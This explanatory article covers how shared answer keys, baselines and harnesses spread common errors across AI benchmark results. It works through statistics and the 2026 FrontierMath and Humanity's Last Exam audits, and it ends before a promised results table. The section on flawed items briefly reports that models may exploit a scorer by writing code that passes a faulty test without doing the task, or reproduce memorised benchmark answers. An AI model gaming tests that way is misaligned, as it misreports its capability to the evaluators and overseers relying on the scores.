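# Shared baselines and test fixtures in AI evaluation: how reuse affects the validity of reported results

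## What are baselines and test fixtures, and how do evaluation results come to share them?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The usual result is the share of tasks the model got right. Liao, Taori and colleagues, in *Are We Learning Yet?*, trace the practice to the 1980s, when the UCI dataset repository and competitions sponsored by two US agencies, DARPA and NIST, made it popular in machine learning. A new method counted as an advance if it beat earlier methods on the same test. Most results are still interpreted through this kind of comparison.

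Evaluators rarely build the whole test themselves. They download the questions, install somebody else's testing software and copy the scores of earlier models from published tables. A shared component is any part of an evaluation that more than one reported result depends on. A flaw in a shared component can distort all of those results, even when the groups that reported them have never been in contact.

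### The parts of one result

A hypothetical benchmark has 200 questions about the records of a fictional hospital, and each question comes with a folder of spreadsheets. One question asks how many patients returned within thirty days of discharge. A developer reports that its new model, Model A, answered 58% of the questions correctly, compared with 41% for its previous model and 74% for professional analysts.

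Each question, with its folder, is an item. The answer key stores the answers that count as correct, such as 212 for the question about returning patients. The model has to open files and run code to find the answer, so the item also needs an environment made up of the spreadsheets, a programming language with certain libraries, and limits on what the model may access. The test fixture is the whole fixed setting for the test, meaning the files, the environment, the tools, any hidden tests, and the state of everything at the start.

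The harness is the software around the model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and retries. It is easy to overlook but can greatly affect results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge. The difference came from the harnesses.

The scorer turns the model's output into a score. For the question about returning patients, a few lines of code compare the model's number with the answer key. Some items also ask for a written explanation, which is scored by an AI judge, a language model that grades the text. Many researchers use "harness" for everything from the prompt to the final metric, including the scorer. The narrower sense, which excludes the scorer, is more useful for tracing errors because an evaluator can replace either one and keep the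 other.

The two numbers beside the 58% are baselines, which are levels of performance that evaluators compare a result with. A baseline can come from an earlier model, a simple method or people. The 41% is a reference score that the developer took from its report on the previous model instead of measuring it again. The 74% is a human baseline, the success rate of twelve analysts hired by the makers of the benchmark. Other benchmarks record how long people take. A weak baseline can make it look as if there was progress when there was none. Liao and colleagues report that in research on recommender systems, a carefully tuned version of an old technique outperformed all the newer methods.

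Some evaluations have parts that this one lacks. When a judge compares answers in pairs, evaluators often compare every other model with one fixed model, called the anchor model. A composite index is a single score computed from several benchmarks, so it includes the components of each.

### Where the word "fixture" comes from

In electronics, a test fixture is a device that holds a circuit board in place while an engineer applies controlled signals to it. Programmers use the word for the starting conditions of a software test. Beck's *Simple Smalltalk Testing*, which presented a small testing framework that programmers later adapted to many other languages, describes a fixture as a configuration whose behaviour the programmer can predict, such as the numbers 1.0 and 2.0 for an arithmetic test or a connection to a known machine for a networking test. Meszaros (2004), in *A Pattern Language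 for Setting Up XUnit Test Fixtures*, widened the definition to everything that must be in place before the test can run, including database records and the state of other systems.

Fixtures take work to write and time to build, so programmers share them. Beck and Gamma, in their guide to the Java version of the framework, recommend using the same fixture code for several tests because it saves a lot of effort. Running time can be just as strong a reason. Meszaros found that tests ran fifty times faster on average with in-memory tables instead of the real database, because each test that uses the database writes records to disk during set-up and deletes them afterwards.

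Beck nevertheless warned against setting up one batch of data and running many tests on it, because "tests end up interacting with one another". If one test deletes a customer record, the next may fail even though the program works correctly. Meszaros lists further problems. A test may pass once and fail on the second run because the first run changed the data. Records added for a new test can break old tests that depend on what the database contained. A reader cannot tell from the test which record determines its outcome. Leftover data is also hard to trace, because the test that fails is usually not the one that left it.

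Beck's remedy was to share the instructions and rebuild the data for every test. Meszaros distinguishes a "standard" fixture, which is one design that many tests use, from a "shared" fixture, which is one built copy that many tests use. In AI evaluation too, rebuilding a fixture prevents interference between runs but doesn't correct faults in its design. If the hospital benchmark gives every model a fresh copy of the folders, no model can spoil the files for the next one, but a column of discharge dates that is corrupt in the original will be corrupt in every copy.

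### Validity and the two kinds of error

Whether such a fault matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the meaning that a report gives to a score. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, take their definition from the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, and stress that a score is not valid or invalid by itself. If a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is reasonable evidence that it can solve linear algebra exercises from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. Some measurement theorists treat validity as a property of the test instead, but the view that ties it to claims is widely held and suits the problem of shared components well. In the hospital example, a badly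 measured human baseline doesn't affect the claim that Model A beats its predecessor, but it does undermine the claim that Model A is still worse than a professional.

Measurement theory separates two kinds of error. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard terms of metrology, describes random error as varying unpredictably when a measurement is repeated, with an average generally taken as zero. If Model A scores 56, 57, 58, 59 and 60% in five runs, the mean is a better estimate than any single run. For the same reason, NIST, the US standards institute, notes that more trials per item can make an accuracy estimate more precise.

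The JCGM defines systematic error as error that stays constant or changes in a predictable way. Suppose the answer key gives the number of returning patients as 212 when the correct number is 221, and nine other stored answers are also wrong. A model that solves all ten of those items loses five percentage points in every run. Averaging a thousand runs would make the score more precise but would not remove the error. When a systematic error enters several results through a shared component, it is a common error, and it does not average out across those results because each of them contains it. A second laboratory that downloads the same answer key repeats the mistake and may take its agreement with the first for confirmation.

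Reuse can turn random error into shared error. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed set of items from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. An estimate of the second depends partly on which questions happen to be chosen. If ten groups each drew their own 200 questions, some sets would be too easy and others too hard, but the average across the groups would be close to the true accuracy. If all ten groups used the same 200 questions, their results would share the same sampling error, and averaging them wouldn't remove it.

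### Why evaluators reuse components

The most obvious reason to reuse baselines and test fixtures is cost. Batzner and colleagues built a public database of more than 200,000 evaluation results, covering 2,273 benchmarks, and conservatively estimated that repeating the runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They left out tests of agents (models that act through tools over many steps), repeated runs and human labelling, which would raise the cost by more orders of magnitude.

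Comparability is a better reason, because it would apply even if evaluators had unlimited money. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It covers only existing evaluations, not how to build new ones. The Network advises evaluators who compare models to use the same scoring criteria and the same graders throughout. It allows more freedom with prompts, since a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. Evaluators who follow this advice deliberately make the scorer a shared component, and they are right to, because with different scorers nobody could tell whether a difference in results came from the models or from the scoring.

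Other components depend on people few evaluators can hire. Grading rubrics for open-ended answers need subject specialists, and a human baseline needs enough qualified participants to be statistically sound. A small group that cannot recruit twelve hospital analysts will cite the existing 74% baseline instead of measuring its own.

Established benchmarks also provide continuity. Evaluators can compare new scores with years of earlier ones and use the earlier ones to check their test set-up. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences, which may reveal that a provider is serving a degraded version of the model. This sensible check can expose a fault in the new set-up, but it will miss a faulty answer key that both parties used, because their scores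 will still agree.

Evaluators also share fixtures because it is convenient. Inspect and Moonshot, two software frameworks for running evaluations, come with many public benchmarks already installed. The Network favours such frameworks because evaluators who write their own code introduce their own bugs. That is probably right, but everyone who uses a framework shares any bug left in it.

However, components with the same name are not always the same. When Batzner and colleagues reran benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation suite, one recipe selected different examples from those in the official records because the order of rows had changed somewhere in the data processing. To sort out such cases, a reader needs the result's provenance, a record of each component's source and version, but published results often lack it. In 98% of the rows in the database, the service or software that ran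 the model was missing or marked as unknown.

### How common reuse is

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the best count of reuse among benchmarks. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Each article introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one.

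| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Wrote at least some new items by hand | 43.3% |
| Reused data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Used human exams or other pre-existing sources | 38.2% |
| Generated items with language models | 31.2% |
| Took all items from another benchmark | 7.7% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |

Only a third of the benchmarks drew on a single source, so the categories overlap, and the share that reused either benchmark data or pre-existing material such as exams must lie between 42.6% and 80.8%. In their recommendations, Bean and colleagues give 38.2% for earlier benchmarks and exams together. That cannot be right if 42.6% reused benchmark data alone, so the itemised figures are safer. They are still approximate, because agreement between two reviewers coding the same article was only moderate (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is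 perfect agreement).

The true extent of reuse is probably larger. The reviewers excluded articles that merely repackaged older benchmarks, and they counted reuse only in the creation of benchmarks. They therefore left out model reports that use existing benchmarks, each of which adds another dependent result.

Bean and colleagues advise authors to prefer new data because reused data limits their choice of task and metric and is more likely to have appeared in models' training data. Reused data also reflects the purpose it was made for. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, and a benchmark made of them will not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Authors who reuse a dataset should document this, report the strengths and weaknesses of the original, explain every change, and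 compare performance on the old and new versions. That comparison requires a bridge run, in which the same models are run on both versions of a component to measure the effect of the change alone.

This advice conflicts with the case for comparability, although one is aimed at the makers of benchmarks and the other at their users. Newly written questions may well contain as many mistakes as old ones, but they have the advantage that the mistakes are different. Some kinds of reuse also do less damage than textbooks predict. Liao and colleagues cite studies of popular image and text benchmarks in which a decade of repeated use had led to little or no overfitting, the tuning of methods to particular test examples. Those studies mostly concerned classification, and they examined whether methods had adapted to the test, not whether the test was correct.

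### Three reports and one answer key

Suppose now that two more groups use the hospital benchmark. A university team tests Model B and reports 61%. A consultancy tests Model C and reports 55%. Both write their own harness, and both conclude, as the developer of Model A did, that AI still trails professional analysts. The dependencies look like this:

- Developer's report on Model A → developer's harness → answer key, version 1.0 → 74% from twelve analysts
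- University's report on Model B → university's harness → answer key, version 1.0 → 74% from twelve analysts
- Consultancy's report on Model C → consultancy's harness → answer key, version 1.0 → 74% from twelve analysts

The three reports reach the same conclusion using the same file of 200 stored answers and the same twelve analysts, so they are not fully independent confirmations, even though their authors differ. The file and the analysts' results are also linked, because the benchmark's makers used the stored answers to mark the analysts' work. The models and harnesses do differ, so a bug in the university's harness would not affect the other two reports.

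## How does one error in a shared component affect many results at once?

A mistake in the hospital benchmark's answer key can change the scores in all three reports. A simple equation helps to show which of their claims survive it:

observed score = true performance + common error + individual error

True performance is the share of questions the model would get right on average if every component worked as intended. The common error is the same in all three reports. The individual error, such as the luck of a single run or a bug in one group's harness, affects only one result.

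Suppose, as before, that mistakes in the key lower every model's score by five percentage points. Leaving individual errors aside, Model B's 61% should be 66% and Model C's 55% should be 60%. The six-point gap between them is still right, because the five points cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Averaging results reduces the individual errors but not the shared one. If n results have independent individual errors with variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors scatter), those errors contribute a variance of only σ²/n to the average, but the average is still five points too low.

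An error that shifts every score by the same amount therefore doesn't change the differences between models or their rankings. It doesn't change trends over time either, provided nobody changed the component during that period. The scores themselves are still wrong by five points, and decisions that depend on a threshold can also be wrong. For example, a hospital that only buys software scoring at least 65% would reject Model B because of mistakes in the answer key.

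How much an error in the answer key distorts a comparison with people depends on how the people were scored. The analysts' 74% comes from the same key, so they lost points too and much of the error cancels. If senior colleagues had marked the analysts by hand, the 74% would be free of the error, and Model B would seem to trail by 13 points instead of the real 8. The human baseline also has its own errors. If the analysts were in a hurry and 74% is four points too low, all three reports understate the gap by four points. An error in a human completion time likewise affects every report that uses it.

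### Many models against one baseline

Any baseline is a measurement, and its random error becomes a common error when several comparisons use it. Suppose a laboratory compares two new models with the same older one. X and Y are the scores of the new models, B is the score of the older model, and all three have independent errors with variance σ². The difference X − B contains two errors, so its variance is 2σ², and the same goes for Y − B. The two differences share only the error in B, so their covariance, which measures how far they vary together, is σ². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives their correlation:

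correlation = σ² / 2σ² = 0.5

If bad luck makes the shared baseline's score, B, three points too low, both new models seem to have gained three points more than they did. An earlier statistician had mistakenly treated such comparisons as independent, which Dunnett (1955) corrected in *A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control*.

Ten comparisons with one baseline therefore provide much less evidence about the average gain than ten separate comparisons would. The average gain of n models is their average score minus B, so its error variance is σ²/n + σ². The average of m fully independent comparisons would have an error variance of 2σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of comparisons:

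m = 2n / (n + 1)

For ten models, m is 20/11, or about 1.8. It never exceeds 2, because adding models does not reduce the error in B. If each score has a standard error of three points, the average gain has a standard error of 3.1 points, but an analyst who treated the ten comparisons as independent would calculate 1.3. An error in B does not change the order of the ten models, because it raises or lowers all ten gains equally.

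Measuring the baseline more often reduces the correlation between comparisons that share it. *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control* (Kudenchuk and Hallstrom, 2008) gives this correlation as 1/(1 + k) when the control group is k times as large as each treatment group. The upper limit on the effective number of independent comparisons is then 1 + k, compared with 2 when the groups are the same size.

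Kudenchuk and Hallstrom focus on a heart failure trial in which a shared control group may have misled doctors. The trial compared an implanted defibrillator and a drug, amiodarone, with one placebo group. Overall, the defibrillator cut deaths by 23% and the drug had no significant effect. Yet both treatments looked much worse, relative to placebo, in patients with more severe heart failure than in patients with a milder form. Kudenchuk and Hallstrom argue that this agreement should have raised suspicion, because treatments with such different overall effects had little reason to agree and both were compared with the same placebo group. Across seven subgroups, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.92, compared with the 0.55 expected from the shared control. When they compared the two treatments directly, without the placebo group, the difference between milder and more severe cases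 was no longer significant.

The argument is plausible but not conclusive. A correlation that high had a 0.052 probability of arising by chance, and Kudenchuk and Hallstrom had only the published figures. The same reasoning applies to AI. If ten models all show a surprising gain on geometry questions over the same baseline, the baseline's geometry score is the first thing to check. A gain that only one of the ten models shows is more likely to come from that model.

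A shared baseline can create a trend out of noise. Researchers sometimes plot gains against baseline scores to see whether the weakest starting points improve most. When chance lowers a baseline score, it raises the gain by the same amount, so noise alone produces a downward slope. *MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026), which compares ways of adapting a language model to many languages, faced this problem in a figure that used the base model's score on both axes. The paper removed the shared noise by taking the base score from a different benchmark than the gain. The slope stayed negative on every benchmark except Taxi1500, so most of the trend was probably real.

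### Flawed items

The example of the five lost points assumed that every model lost the same amount. Flawed items rarely lower every model's score equally, because a model can only lose credit for items it would otherwise have got right.

Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, describe the outcome of any evaluation as a response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. Their data for SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, has 134 rows and 500 columns. (Each row is a model together with its harness.) One wrong item is one column, so it can alter 134 scores at once, each by up to 0.2 percentage points. With more flawed items, the effect on a model's score is:

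observed accuracy = (1 − f)a + fg

Here f is the flawed share of the items, a is the model's accuracy on sound items, and g is the rate at which it gets credit on flawed ones. Suppose 30% of the stored answers are wrong and the models never give a stored wrong answer, so f = 0.3 and g = 0. A model with a true accuracy of 90% then scores 0.7 × 90% = 63%, and a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 56%. The table shows some other ways the same 30% of items could fail.

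| What happens on the flawed items | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because all items are sound | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| No answer gets credit | 63% | 56% | 7 |
| Every answer gets credit | 93% | 86% | 7 |
| The key marks one of three wrong options as correct | 64% | 58% | 6 |
| The weaker model has memorised 30% of the wrong answers | 63% | 65% | −2 |

When no answer gets credit, the stronger model loses 27 points and the weaker one 24. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of the error and preserves the ranking, but it understates the improvement as 7 points instead of 10. Comparisons of error rates are distorted more. The stronger model actually makes half as many mistakes as the weaker one (10% against 20%), but the observed error rates are 37% and 44%, a reduction of only about a sixth.

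When g = 0, the error also limits a model that answers every item correctly to a score of 70%. As models approach that score, their progress will seem to stall, and observers may blame the models. A score above 70% would be a warning sign, since the model must have received credit on items where a correct answer earns none.

The multiple-choice case is slightly worse for the stronger model, because a model gets credit on a flawed item only by choosing the wrong option that the key marks as correct, and the stronger model chooses wrong options less often. If the models' mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the stronger model gets credit on 3.3% of the flawed items and the weaker one on 6.7%.

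Anyone who knows f and g can reverse the formula to get a = (observed accuracy − fg)/(1 − f), but the result is sensitive to f. With g = 0, an observed accuracy of 63% means a true accuracy of 90% if 30% of the items are flawed, but only 79% if 20% are. Rescoring the models on only the sound items is safer, but it requires knowing which items are flawed.

### When rankings break

Rankings can change when g differs between models. Writing the formula for two models and subtracting gives:

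observed gap = (1 − f)(a₁ − a₂) + f(g₁ − g₂)

If both models have the same g, the second term disappears and the better model stays ahead. If the weaker model gets more credit on the flawed items, it can overtake the better one. With 30% of items flawed and a true gap of ten points, it needs a lead of more than 23 points on the flawed items to do so. In the last row of the table, it leads by 30 points on those items and scores higher overall.

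The share of flawed items limits how much they can distort a comparison between two models. If 5% of the items are flawed, and one model gets full credit on them while the other gets none, the gap between their scores would move by five points. That is enough to reverse the order of close competitors, but not to hide a true gap of ten points.

A model can get credit on a wrong item if it has seen the key. If the benchmark's answers were in its training data, it may reproduce the wrong number stored for the question about returning patients. A model can also exploit the scorer, for example by writing code that passes a faulty test without doing the task. Both may be more common among newer models. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of evidence that developers increasingly tune training data to resemble benchmark tasks. If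 that tuning also raises g, part of the apparent progress over time comes from the flawed items. Psychometricians say an item shows differential item functioning when it favours one group of test takers over another of equal ability. An item whose wrong answer only some models have memorised fits that description.

The flawed share f can also differ between models if they were not all tested on the same items. Truong and Koyejo describe such a case in LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of competitive programming problems. Newer models were tested on all 1,055 problems, but older ones were tested on only the first 713 or 880. If the later problems contained more mistakes than the earlier ones, the newer models would lose more points, and subtracting one model's score from another's would no longer remove the error.

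### What the standard statistical methods correct

Statisticians have good tools for random error and some kinds of dependence, and Miller (2024) adapted several of them for AI evaluation in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set of similar questions, and splits the score on each question into that question's average and a random part with a mean of zero. To get the standard error of the overall score, he divides the variance of the question scores by the number of questions and takes the square root.

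Model A's score of 58% on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.5 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 65%, so the differences between Models A, B and C could easily be due to chance. Miller calculates that, under reasonable assumptions, a benchmark needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference.

Sharing questions helps when comparing two models, because an analyst can subtract their scores question by question and calculate the standard error of those paired differences. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so a sample with unusually many hard questions lowers both scores, and the subtraction removes much of that effect. If the question scores of Models A and B have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 4.9 points to 3.5. Their three-point difference remains inconclusive, but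 an eight-point difference would be significant only with pairing.

Miller's other main correction is for related questions. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Ten such questions therefore provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Clustered standard errors account for this by adding the covariance between questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 given by the ordinary formula. Standard errors that are too small seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines understate them by 40 to 60%.

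Comparing more than two models also raises the chance of finding a false difference, because there are more pairs to test. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models that answered the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the usual 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations. Six independent tests would have done so in about 26%, so the dependence between the tests lowered the rate but left it well above 5%. He then compared six small models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five of the fifteen pairs differed significantly before he corrected for the number of comparisons, and three did afterwards.

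Dunnett's procedure covers the narrower case in which every comparison is with the same control. It uses the correlation of 0.5 derived above to calculate how large a difference must be for all the conclusions to hold at once with 95% confidence. With plenty of data, the difference must exceed 1.96 times its standard error for one comparison and 2.75 times for nine. If nine new models and their baseline each had an independent standard error of 3.5 points, a gain would need to be nearly 14 points instead of 10.

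Dunnett also worked out that, for p treatments, the control should get about √p times as many observations as each treatment. A laboratory with nine new models should therefore run the baseline about three times as often as each model. But a group that copies a reference score from a table does not run the baseline at all.

Some trial statisticians think corrections for multiple comparisons are often unnecessary. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, argue that journals and regulators should not require them when a trial tests distinct treatments. That is reasonable for ten developers who each want to know whether their own model beats the baseline, because the number of other developers doesn't affect the answer. It is less reasonable for someone who looks through all ten results and reports the largest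 gain. In either case, a shared baseline that scores low by chance can produce several false positives at once.

### Why these methods miss a bias that all results share

None of these methods can detect an error shared by every score, because they use only the scores. If every model's true performance were five points higher and the shared error five points more negative, the observed scores would be the same, and so would every difference, standard error and correlation calculated from them.

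In Miller's equation, the random part of each score has a mean of zero by definition, so a wrong stored answer can only change the question's average. The formula then gives a sound estimate of the average score under the faulty key. For the model with a true accuracy of 90% that scores 63%, the confidence interval runs from 60% to 66% on 1,000 questions and from about 62% to 64% on 10,000, still far from 90%.

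Paired differences can make a faulty benchmark look more reliable than it is. Suppose the scores of the 90% and 80% models are uncorrelated on sound items. If both models always fail the 30% of items that are flawed, their correlation across the whole benchmark rises to 0.63. An analyst would probably conclude that the same questions are hard for both models.

Clustering fails for a different reason. It estimates the effect of a shared passage from how much scores vary between passages, so it needs many passages. If all the questions depend on one answer key, they form a single cluster, and there is no other cluster to compare it with. Miller's formula then gives a standard error of practically zero, because the deviations from the average cancel out.

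In an example from Dunnett's paper, a manufacturer measures the breaking strength of cloth from a standard process and three new ones. The standard cloth breaks at 50 pounds on average and the best new cloth at 61, so with Dunnett's margin of 11 pounds, the improvement lies between 0 and 22 pounds. If the testing machine reads five pounds too low for every piece, the measured strengths are wrong but the improvements are still correct. If the standard cloth alone came from a bad roll and should have held 55 pounds, all three improvements are five pounds too large. The margin allows for variation between pieces from the same roll, but not for a bad roll.

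Even a null test would not reveal a wrong answer key. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses a null test that compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is known to be zero. This is a good way to check whether a procedure reports differences that don't exist, but a wrong answer key lowers both samples' scores equally, so the test still shows no difference.

König and colleagues distinguish statistical validity (whether an estimate is reliable given a limited sample) from construct validity (whether the researchers measured what they meant to measure). They wrote about experiments on how to train models, but the distinction applies here too. A wrong answer key is a problem of construct validity, so error bars don't account for it.

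Evaluators can use information from outside the scores to tell a shared error from true performance. A specialist can check the stored answers, or an evaluator can do a bridge run with a second answer key. Statistics can suggest which questions to check. NIST used the results of 22 models to estimate the difficulty of every question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and notes that such estimates can help identify problematic questions. If all 22 models fail a question, it may be very hard or its stored answer may be wrong, and someone has to work through it to find out which.

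## What happens to published scores when shared questions or answer keys turn out to be wrong?

In 2026, reviewers rechecked FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, two of the best-known tests of advanced AI. Both contained far more errors than most users had assumed, and correcting the errors raised all models' scores.

### The errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days to solve. The research group Epoch AI developed it with more than 60 mathematicians and funding from OpenAI. The first version grew to 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, which start at undergraduate level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a script compares that answer with the stored one. Most answers are large numbers or complicated expressions, which a model has less than a 1% chance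 of guessing. If the stored answer is wrong, almost no model will get credit, even if it solves the problem.

Early estimates of FrontierMath's error rate were low. At the benchmark's launch, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, and compared this to the error rate in ImageNet, an older benchmark of labelled photographs. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) cited an earlier estimate of 7%, reported that the group knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious.

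In a notice dated 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that the group believed most of the flags were valid. The final count was even higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records the corrections in the second version, released on 12 June:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
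|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

If the sample from 2024 was typical of the later set, the second reviewers noticed only about one flawed problem in eight. This is probably partly because checking such a problem thoroughly takes about as long as solving it. A reviewer who reads the author's solution instead can easily accept the same mistake.

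Three problems that Epoch AI had already fixed in January 2026 show how models lost points. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch's archived page for the first version, the script for one problem had a fault that affected the scores of GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2, all of which had solved the problem. The other two problems had mistakes in their wording. One of these was from the small public set, and several models had correctly answered it as printed.

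### Scores before and after the correction

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that model rankings were similar on the new version and scores were higher across the board. It did not print old and new scores side by side, but other sources allow a comparison for two of OpenAI's models.

| Model and problem set | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 50% | 82.5% |
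| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 38% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.5, Tier 4 | 35.4% | about 75% |

GPT-5.4 Pro's old scores come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and its new scores come from The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmark results. Errors in the benchmark can explain almost all of the difference between the old and new scores. If GPT-5.4 Pro solved 82.5% of the sound problems in Tiers 1–3 and got no credit on the 43% with errors, the formula for flawed items gives an old score of 47%, close to the actual 50%. For Tier 4, the formula gives 36%, compared with an actual score of 38%.

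The jump for GPT-5.5 is harder to explain. OpenAI published the old score, 35.4%, when it launched the model. The new score, 75%, comes from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, which cites Epoch. Both scores exclude the two public Tier 4 problems, so the old score means 17 of 48 problems and the new one means about 31 of 41. Epoch corrected at most 12 of those 41. Even if GPT-5.5 had solved all 12, and all 17 problems it solved earlier had stayed in the set, it would have reached only 29 of 41, or 71%. At least a small part of the gain must therefore come from chance or different test settings, so the roughly 40-point difference between the published scores does not measure the effect of the errors alone.

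Models soon scored highly on the corrected benchmark. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Its *GPT-5.2* page now lists 100% as the best Tier 4 score on version 2.

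A perfect score is good evidence that the corrected answer key is right, since no model could match 41 such answers by luck. The evidence would be weaker if the model had seen some of the answers in training, and OpenAI has access to part of the benchmark. Epoch AI has since introduced a benchmark of 68 problems that were unsolved as of August 2026. Models answer with proofs that the software Lean can check, so there is no answer key to get wrong, although a problem statement could still contain a mistake.

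### A conclusion that depended on the error rate

In October 2025, before the audit, Epoch AI tried to estimate what share of the Tiers 1–3 problems at least one model of the time could solve given enough attempts. It ran GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems. GPT-5 solved 29% of them in a single run and 46% across all 32 runs. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, so the total seemed unlikely to pass 50%.

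Runs of other models raised the share of problems solved at least once to 57%, or 165 of 290. Epoch then added seven percentage points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and six for further runs of all other models, which gave an upper limit of 70%. The last step was a subtraction:

100% − 70% within reach − 10% with errors = 20% out of reach

With the 43% that Epoch later found for Tiers 1–3, the result is −13%. A negative share is impossible, so either the limit of 70% was too high or models had received credit on some flawed problems. Either way, the calculation no longer supports the claim that a fifth of the benchmark's problems were sound but beyond the models' abilities.

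No model had solved 125 of the private problems, and Epoch later corrected or removed 128 problems in Tiers 1–3, including any in the public set of ten. The two groups are unlikely to match exactly, but errors probably explain much of what looked like difficulty. Errors may also explain why GPT-5 had no success when Epoch, at the time, gave it another 100 attempts at each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems. Extra attempts don't help when the stored answer is wrong, so these failures are weaker evidence that the problems were too hard than they seemed.

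The errors also distorted a forecast. Epoch projected that a model would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. On the old version, the highest score in OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.5 was 52.4%, so progress seemed to be behind the projection. On the new version, Claude Fable 5 reached 87% before the end of June. Epoch had stated its assumed error rate and shown its arithmetic, so readers can redo the estimate.

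### The verification of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult questions in mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the question, the final answer and the reference solution of every item separately. The work had two stages:

1. Outside specialists judged each part of the item. Several leading models also attempted it eight times each, and the team compared their answers with the stored one. Internal experts then weighed the evidence, and approved an item only if they found no problem with its question or answer.
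2. For items that seemed repairable, two independent teams of experts each proposed a correction that kept the original purpose of the question. Models could suggest further corrections, and internal experts chose or combined the proposals. This stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can usually settle whether an answer is right.

| Outcome | Items | Share |
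|---|---|---|
| Verified without changes | 668 | 26.7% |
| Revised and then verified | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

The uncertain items are those the experts could not settle, for example because they disagreed or the question depended on an unstated convention. Zhai and colleagues kept these items in the dataset and noted what kind of specialist could resolve each one. This is better than deleting them, since an item that one team couldn't verify may still be correct.

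One revised item concerns speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question asked how often the target accepts a proposal when the same model plays both roles. The stored answer was "less than 1", because graphics processors can produce slightly different numbers for the same calculation. In theory, the acceptance rate is the smaller of 1 and the ratio of the two models' probabilities, which is exactly 1 for identical models, so the team changed the answer to 1. The original answer was defensible for real hardware, so some corrections depend on how a specialist interprets the question.

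The 1,143 revisions do not mean that 1,143 stored answers were wrong. In many cases only the reference solution needed changing, which has no effect on scores. Zhai and colleagues therefore measured the effect on items with a changed question or answer. They ran each model five times on the text-only questions of both versions, with the same system prompt. This is a proper bridge run, and it gave the following accuracies in percent:

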